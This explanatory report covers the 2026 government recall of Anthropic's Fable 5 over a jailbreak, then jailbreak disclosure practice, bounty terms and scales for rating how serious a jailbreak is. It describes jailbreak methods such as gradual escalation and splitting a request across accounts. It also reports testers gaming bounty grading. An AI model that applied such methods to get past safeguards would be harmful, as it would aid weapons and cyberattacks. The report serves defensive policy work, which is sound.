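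Officials say they did not rely on Amazon's account alone. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had shown the findings to the National Security Agency (NSA). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

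Besides the bypass, the government was concerned about foreign use of the models. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

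Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account of how that mistrust developed. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

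These suspicions help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, so concern about who those partners were would be a better reason to restrict it than a jailbreak of Fable 5.

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials also described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Multiple sources told Fox Business the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of an executive order of 2 June, which called for a voluntary scheme for officials to examine models before release.

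People close to Anthropic dispute this account. They say the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The order could still have been reasonable if the new evidence of the bypass was strong enough to justify officials changing their minds.

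### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic's argument depends on the bypass giving attackers no new capability. If other public models can find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 takes almost nothing from attackers but deprives defenders of a useful tool. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Moussouris, who also signed, said the others had not yet read Amazon's report, so their support reflects their view of the model's value to defenders more than an assessment of the bypass.

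A harmless demonstration can still be a sign that the safeguards are weak, depending partly on how common narrow jailbreaks are. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, and its own tests before launch had found some. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular simple task. If both good and bad safeguards have such gaps, finding one more is little reason to think that Fable 5's safeguards are weak.

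The ease of the bypass is stronger evidence for the government's case. Amazon's researchers found it within two days of release, and Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris considered it easy. The classifiers may have had a wide gap, or the request may have been so close to ordinary programming that a well-designed classifier should have allowed it, which is roughly Moussouris's view.

On 12 June, officials had no published evidence showing which explanation was right. A temporary suspension can be reasonable in that position if the harm that could occur during an investigation outweighs what users would lose, even if the danger later proves small. But the order effectively removed the model from everyone, including people who used it for work unrelated to security. Sending all requests involving code to Opus 4.8 while the two sides investigated would have been less drastic. It would have inconvenienced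 programmers but left the model available for everything else. But it would not have addressed the suspicions about foreign access to Mythos.

### Whether the same standard would stop every release

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that an industry-wide standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument holds only if every new model has narrow jailbreaks and finding one is enough to trigger a recall.

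The first is well supported, since Cisco and the GAO got past the safeguards of every model or product they tested. The second is uncertain because the government never published its standard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no current developer could provide. But Sacks's argument suggests a narrower rule that would apply only if the developer considered the underlying model too dangerous for the public. That rule would not affect most models, but it could still block the most capable ones. It could also discourage developers from being frank about what their models can do, because admitting that a model is dangerous would make a recall more likely.

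The government evidently did not go on to enforce a rule against all jailbreaks. It allowed Fable 5 to return while Anthropic still said that full robustness was probably impossible. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 after the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in it, though OpenAI may have fixed them first. These releases do not refute Anthropic's argument, which was about what would happen if the government applied such a rule consistently.

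### What a government should know before it acts

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria the department would use to restore access. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by 12 June and that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

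Some of these questions would be quick to answer. Anthropic had already compared the demonstration with other models' abilities by the evening of the order. CAISI could repeat that comparison and try the bypass on harder code. The government would have good reason to keep the technique secret, but it could publish the results without revealing how the bypass worked. Before acting, officials would also need to know how soon the developer could block the technique and who would lose access in the meantime.

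Kessler answered demands for more process by saying that the law did not require it. The government issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Kessler told Congress that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal approval from other departments. That lets the government move quickly in an emergency, but it also means fewer people check the evidence. When a member of Congress asked about relying on developers to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models' distribution if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

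The legal basis is also contested. Export control experts told Reuters that export rules do not control remote use, which is how people generally use AI models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how to avoid or reverse a similar order.

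The lack of published criteria also makes other motives harder to rule out. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denies that this dispute had any connection with the export controls. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the action reflected "objective national security concerns or something else".

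### Anthropic's commitments to the government

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic's staff will also help these partners test the safeguards before a broad release. Earlier access could reveal disagreements before the public depends on a model, but it would not necessarily have prevented the events of June. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release, and the dispute began with a technique that Amazon found afterwards.

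The promise to share information is more relevant to that problem. Anthropic will notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently. It will also provide its threat intelligence reports before publication and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Deciding what is significant still takes some judgement, which is partly why Anthropic and other companies began drafting a common severity scale. Amazon had told Anthropic about its bypass before the order, so an agreed way to pass on such findings might have given officials Anthropic's technical assessment earlier.

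Anthropic also promised to work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation. It will set up dedicated teams and provide what it calls a significant allocation of computing power for joint research, but it did not specify the amount.

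## Whether to publish a jailbreak, and how to report one

Amazon told Anthropic privately about its researchers' bypass of Fable 5, while Pliny announced his on X. People who find jailbreaks have no agreed rule about whom to tell, how much detail to give or how long to wait before publishing. Their choices depend largely on whether they expect the developer to respond and whether they think it can fix the problem.

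### Publish, stay silent or set a deadline

People who publish jailbreaks immediately argue that companies ignore private warnings, that attackers can find the same jailbreaks anyway, and that publicity forces companies to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, oppose posting powerful jailbreaks openly, but they describe a case that supports the claim that companies ignore private warnings. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety non-profit MATS, e-mailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, has found other developers more willing to listen, but he and Barton-Cooper write that these developers dispute how serious a finding is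 and set their own timetable for fixing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI want reports about biological weapons to stay private, and their bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Any reader can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and some readers may be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

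The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure with a limit on how long the finder must wait before publishing. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to put it off. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies this approach to flaws its models find in other people's software. The limit is 90 days for flaws Anthropic reports in 2026. From January 2027 it will be 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or less if a patch comes sooner.

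A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that $N_p$ people would misuse a jailbreak after publication and the developer would then fix it in $t_p$ days. If the finder reported it privately instead, $N_s$ attackers would discover it for themselves and the fix would take $t_s$ days. Publishing at once leads to fewer days of misuse only if

$$N_p t_p < N_s t_s$$

If 500 people would use a published jailbreak for two days, and only five would find it themselves, publishing is the better choice only if the private fix would take more than 200 days. A company that never responds will eventually pass that point, which is the best argument for a deadline. But this calculation counts all users equally. With biological weapons, one capable attacker matters more than hundreds of curious users, so a finder has reason to be more cautious than the calculation implies.

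Whether attackers can find the same jailbreaks anyway depends on the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a study by one of them in which combining simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four frontier models. For models that weak, publishing one more adds little. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so publishing one would give attackers something they would otherwise have to spend a lot of money to find.

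Publicity sometimes leads a company to fix a jailbreak, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o prompt that Pliny posted in 2024. But a company under pressure may block the published text and leave the underlying weakness in place. In late 2023, small changes in wording made some old prompts work again on GPT-3.5.

### Whether a developer can fix a jailbreak

A deadline makes sense only if the developer can do something useful before it expires. OpenAI's 2024 rules for its software bounty on the Bugcrowd platform excluded jailbreaks because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google also argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, but they disagree because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

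Which side is right depends on the attack. A developer can quickly recognise a prompt that people copy word for word. It can also train a classifier against a technique, as Anthropic did with Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 within about three weeks of the model's release. Attackers can then look for variations. Gradual escalation has no fixed wording to block, so a developer needs a safeguard that reads the whole conversation. Decomposition may leave no faulty answer to correct. A 90-day limit could pass without any change, and publishing the details would then help attackers without producing a fix.

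Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of a flaw if the flaw is clearly undesirable, could soon help someone cause real harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. It puts universal jailbreaks in this group, along with the most serious failures involving cyberattacks or biology, and treats most other undesirable behaviour separately. Requiring a feasible fix makes sense for most flaws, but a dangerous attack without one is also a good reason to warn the developer early. Anthropic may rate a jailbreak as more severe if it has no near-term fix.

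Anthropic usually waits 30 days after a software patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. A jailbreak fix doesn't need this delay if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can update the model for everyone at once. But with open-weight models, nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Where to send a report

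In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbots' outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one. Anthropic and OpenAI now run ongoing bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, but the ways to report other jailbreaks vary a good deal.

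| Channel | Subject | Payment | Who can report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public biology form | Universal jailbreaks | None mentioned | Anyone | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | No NDA, but agreed timing |
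| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000, less for partial success | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| Google's in-product reports | Individual answers | None mentioned | Users | None mentioned |

People who join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its classifiers. Anthropic sets payments using an internal rubric and its own discretion, and pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and they belong to it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, and must keep the questions and details of the classifiers secret. Anthropic can publish whatever they submit.

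In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its temporary GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. The April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied the NDA to all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The April terms also required a single prompt that could get answers to all five test questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. This rule suits a prompt that people can copy, but a conversation adapted to the model's replies might not qualify, and decomposing a request across several accounts would not. A bounty with these rules could therefore go unclaimed even if the model were vulnerable to attacks that spread a request across many turns or accounts.

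The bounties also cover fewer kinds of weapons than they used to. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had ten questions on biology and chemistry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Anthropic's terms refer only to biological threats, and OpenAI now describes its test as a biosafety challenge. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons may therefore have no bounty to claim.

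OpenAI can pay much more for software flaws than for jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can earn a base payment of up to $100,000, and up to $172,000 in total. Ordinary critical flaws in its core products have a base payment of up to $30,000, so a universal biology jailbreak earns more than most of them. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the most resistant models would cost over $14,000. To break even, a researcher would then need at least a 28% chance of winning OpenAI's reward, or 40% for Anthropic's maximum. The estimate may not apply to the questions used in the bounties, but it suggests that the rewards could attract specialists who expect to succeed and would be a poor gamble for most amateurs.

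Low rewards could also lead people to sell jailbreaks elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that without a legitimate, well-paid channel, a malicious researcher may be tempted to use the black market. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is open to anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that it pays nothing, requires no NDA, and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these better terms to government pressure after the Fable 5 dispute rather than to any difference in risk. The timing supports this explanation, but the subject may matter too, because publishing a cyber jailbreak can help defenders find and repair software, whereas a biology jailbreak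 gives the public little it can use to protect itself. Anthropic also promised a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks. The program accepts, for example, prompt injections that take over a victim's agent at least half the time. It may also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they could directly harm users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026). The requirement for such steps is similar to OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks in 2024.

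According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its software bounty and sends reports of content violations elsewhere. For jailbreaks, it relies on reports users make inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting options and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate legal form asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country, and Google does not promise to act on it. Neither option lets the user explain a method that works on many questions, which is the information a developer most needs.

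Google is much more open about software flaws. It announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports that are submitted after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, except for some involving unreleased products. Each report will be published at least 30 days after the fix. Jailbreaks that Google handles as product feedback would not be included.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI refers people to the e-mail address that Barton-Cooper used. His experience is only one case, but a company could easily prevent similar ones by giving each report a case number and a date by which a person will reply.

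### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains one, but the policy doesn't cover adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. In the same document, Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by e-mail, with enough detail to reproduce them, but someone who sends one can't be sure that the safe harbour applies. The same problem arises with the software bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026, which put jailbreaks out of scope and give another address for reporting them.

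Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, even when the research clearly falls within the policy. It promises not to take legal action, but says nothing about account bans. People who join its biology bounty are in a better position because Anthropic gives them a model they have permission to attack.

Governments have done little to clarify the legal position of people who find jailbreaks. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on working with security researchers, including safe-harbour language, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills and found no safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, so they would not make such research illegal, but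 the uncertainty they leave may discourage it.

A company could extend its safe harbour to jailbreaks without protecting every attacker by covering only people who use their own accounts, obtain no more harmful material than they need to show the jailbreak works, keep that material private and report the jailbreak promptly. An attacker might still claim to be a researcher after getting caught, so the company could require the report to arrive before it contacts the person about the activity.

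### What critics want to change

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaints are that NDAs are too broad, that developers grade reports about their own models, that researchers lack legal protection, and that nobody has a clear way to report a jailbreak that affects several companies. They also say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological weapons. That is overstated in Anthropic's case, because its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a public form for universal jailbreaks of this kind. But *Public Vulnerability Reporting* doesn't promise a reply or say whether the person reporting may later publish, so the form meets only part of their objection.

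Their complaint about NDAs is stronger. The terms of Anthropic's biology bounty set no date after which a participant may discuss a jailbreak, even though Anthropic imposes deadlines on other organisations when it reports software flaws to them. Anthropic's policy for outsiders who report software flaws to it supports their right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written notice and sets no fixed deadline for giving it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay.

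They want NDAs to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. Developers might reply that even a general description helps a skilled attacker, particularly when the fix is incomplete. That objection has some merit, but Anthropic has itself published general descriptions of attacks that testers found against its classifiers, so it evidently considers some disclosure safe once a defence exists.

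Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and overrides would be counted in published statistics. Developers have an incentive to grade their own models leniently, since they advertise how well those models withstand outside testing. They may object that a public rubric would help people win rewards with answers that have no practical value. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 tests did this by exploiting the grading. Publishing the scoring rules while keeping the questions secret would reduce that risk and still let outside experts check whether the rules make sense.

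The call for year-round reporting has partly succeeded, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties are now ongoing. Opening similar channels for every kind of harm would take more staff. Google says it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of software flaws as in 2023 and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find flaws and write about them. A paid channel for jailbreaks would probably have the same problem. Developers could limit the work by requiring each report to include a demonstration that their own software can replay before a person reads the report.

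Fear of lawsuits may be another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid recording risks because plaintiffs could later use the records to prove negligence. They also point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This is evidence that liability worries developers, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Having too few staff to read reports could also explain SpaceXAI's silence.

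### The precedent of CERT/CC

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, worked with the affected companies on fixes, and arranged a period of secrecy before issuing a public advisory. No single company controls the report, so none can suppress it indefinitely.

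An AI clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks all year, check who was submitting them and grade them by one standard. It would warn all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep each jailbreak secret for a limited period while they responded. Participating companies would fund the rewards for researchers. After the secrecy period, the clearinghouse would help researchers publish their work. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Buyers and governments would then have better evidence than companies' own claims, although a model could have more reported jailbreaks because more people tested it.

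Software disclosure is a useful but incomplete model for reporting jailbreaks. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* for a separate process because machine learning raises problems that software disclosure was not designed for. A software flaw often affects several companies because they use the same code, so a coordinator can identify many of them from their products. A jailbreak can work on models that share no code, so the coordinator has to test each one. Testing requires permission to attack the models and sometimes involves handling dangerous answers.

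A jailbreak is also harder to declare fixed than a software flaw. A patch may close the flaw completely, but a new classifier may block 99% of attempts and still miss a variation. The clearinghouse and the companies would need to agree on how often a fix had to work, against which variations, and how many harmless requests it could block.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps different people than publishing a software advisory does. After an advisory, users can install an update or turn off the affected feature. The people at risk from a biological weapon may never have used the model, and a published jailbreak gives them no way to protect themselves. Publication mainly helps other developers, researchers and officials, who can often learn enough without the working prompt.

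A strict deadline would therefore be dangerous for some jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's rules for software from January 2027, Barton-Cooper could have turned to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply from SpaceXAI and published after 30. Releasing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons at that point would have exposed the public to the risk he was trying to prevent. A safer rule would make public the jailbreak's existence, its general type, the affected model and the company's response when the deadline expired. The company would still face public pressure, and the clearinghouse could keep the prompt private for as long as it worked.

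### Reporting to several companies at once

Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. In its policies for ordinary software flaws, it says it will never try to stop them from doing so. But the NDA for its biology bounty forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, so a researcher who finds one that also works on another company's model may not know which rule applies.

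Reporting a flaw to each organisation separately also takes a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the researchers they consulted did not know that these channels existed, or did not know which one to use.

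FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool. Its creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, before releasing it on 1 July 2026. It asks a few questions to classify the problem, then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are compulsory. The person reporting can download the finished report in a standard machine-readable format, or choose which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it.

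CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's specialists review reports from FLARE-AI and, when they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw. They have long experience coordinating disclosures, but they can't force a developer to change its model.

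There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. At launch, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Zhu and colleagues give no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. The most useful test would be to follow a set of reports and record how many reached every affected company, how many received a reply and how long each fix took.

Sending a dangerous jailbreak to more people also increases the chance of a leak. If each of twelve recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. FLARE-AI helps limit this risk by letting the person reporting the jailbreak choose who receives it. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a coordinator could first send companies a general warning, then give the working prompt only to those that have a secure way to test it.

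Companies can also share findings directly with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely to exchange jailbreaks, defensive methods and training data for safeguards, and to publish how much they use it. The Forum could report how many jailbreaks its members had shared, and how often another member had changed its safeguards as a result, without revealing the jailbreaks themselves.

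## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer or government that receives a jailbreak report has to decide how quickly to act on it. A success rate gives little guidance because it measures how often safeguards fail but not what an attacker gains when they do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes, for each of 54 models, the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates help buyers compare models, but they don't describe any particular jailbreak technique.

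A technique's success rate is a poor guide to its urgency. Suppose one technique makes a model swear in 95 tries out of 100. Another works in only 5 tries out of 100, but it gets the model to find a serious flaw in widely used software that no other tool can find. The second is far more urgent, and an attacker who tries it 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that AI developers need something similar because they will never eliminate jailbreaks. It cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof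 does not establish how hard it is to find the prompts that get through, so developers still need a way to rank them.

Three systems now exist for rating how serious a jailbreak is. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme covering many companies' models, describes its system in *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, after its dispute with the US government over Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework that November, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it in detail.

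| | 0DIN | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Vendors, models and subjects affected; quality of the answers | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Scale | 0 to 10 | Levels 0 to 4 | Four scores from 0 to 3, combined into a rating from low to critical |
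| Who grades | 0DIN | Anthropic, for reports on Fable 5 | Meant for developers and security researchers |
| Subjects | Several, from copyright to weapons | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Baseline of existing tools | No | Yes | Yes |

### Breadth and quality in 0DIN's framework

0DIN calculates its score as

$$10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

where every variable runs from 0 to 1. $BV$ is the share of the tested vendors whose models the technique works on, and $BM$ is the share of the tested models. 0DIN caps these counts at five vendors and 31 models. $RT$, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works, or zero if nobody can adapt it to another subject. $FD$, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, including how detailed, correct and plausible they are.

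Take an invented technique that works on two of five vendors, six of 20 models and three of four subjects, with answers that average 80% for quality. Its score is

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.15 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.1$$

A technique that worked on only one of the 20 models but got perfect answers on all four subjects would score about 6.6. One that worked on every model and subject, with answers averaging 70%, would score 9.1. But if the single model in the first case were much more capable than the others, its developer might reasonably consider that jailbreak more serious.

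The emphasis on breadth suits 0DIN's purpose. According to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, the company uses the framework to sort hundreds of bounty submissions a month, and a technique that works across the industry is useful for many developers to know about. But the formula does not measure whether an answer gives an attacker anything new. It also gives each subject equal weight, so reproducing a copyrighted book raises $RT$ as much as helping with a nerve agent.

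0DIN does make some allowance for weak safeguards. It accepts only techniques that work on at least one model outside xAI's Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, because it has found those models too willing to break content rules. In the other two systems, weakly guarded models have a much larger effect, because their capabilities lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other models.

### Capability gain in Anthropic's draft

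Anthropic starts with capability gain, which it measures against the tools an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. A technique scores lower if many of its outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

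Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

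Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense if the underlying factors multiply. Suppose that the risk is

$$R = G \times B \times W \times D$$

where the letters stand for gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. If each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same amount, adding points is the same as multiplying the factors. A jailbreak with no gain has $G = 0$, so the risk is zero however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic's rule has the same effect, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak at level 0.

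Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would provide a substantial capability gain. The gain is zero if a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the flaw, because it is now well known and every scanner detects it. Only the first jailbreak rates above level 0, even though the model's output is essentially the same in both cases.

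Anthropic may raise the calculated level, for instance if one output is dangerous enough by itself or if several open findings are worse in combination, but may not lower it. This stops a developer from using its discretion to play down a jailbreak after scoring it. But the individual scores still involve judgement, and a developer that wanted a low rating could score capability gain low.

The rule also provides no way to lower a total that is too high. If all four axes ran from 0 to 4 and counted equally, a public, automatic technique that worked on everything but barely improved on existing tools could score $1+4+4+4=13$. A confidential technique that gave experts a major new ability against a few targets, but took a lot of work, might score $4+1+1+0=6$. Anthropic could raise the second rating but not lower the first. The ranking would be right only if a point for being easy to discover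 mattered as much as a point for capability gain.

Publishing a technique raises its discoverability score, so the same jailbreak can be rated higher after a researcher posts it than after a private report. This makes sense for measuring immediate danger, but it would be a bad basis for payment, because a privately reported jailbreak is just as valuable to the developer. Anthropic applies the scale to its cyber programme on HackerOne, which doesn't have this problem because it doesn't pay researchers.

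### What the Forum changed

The Forum kept the same basic structure. The Forum's capability scope corresponds to Anthropic's breadth, its ease of deployment to ease of weaponization, and its ease of discovery to discoverability. The Forum groups the first two components under severity and the other two under likelihood. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the new one.

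The most important change is to the role of capability gain. In Anthropic's draft, it can end the scoring, but otherwise it is one of four numbers added together. The Forum uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling should prevent the problem in the example above, where a technique that adds little capability gets a high rating because it is public and easy to use. The floor should keep a major gain from getting a low rating because it is hard to obtain. Anthropic also uses the word "floor", but for the calculated level, which it may not go below.

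The Forum has also redefined the top score for capability gain. A 3 now means that the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model without safeguards. To show this, a tester has to try the technique on tasks that need the model's full ability. A demonstration on easy flaws, like those in Amazon's report on Fable 5, would not be enough.

The new definition is ambiguous for weak models. If a technique removes all the safeguards from a model that can do no more than ordinary hacking tools, the jailbreak seems to deserve both a 3, because the safeguards failed completely, and a 0, because the attacker gains nothing. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests a score of 0. An explicit rule would prevent two graders from giving the same jailbreak opposite scores.

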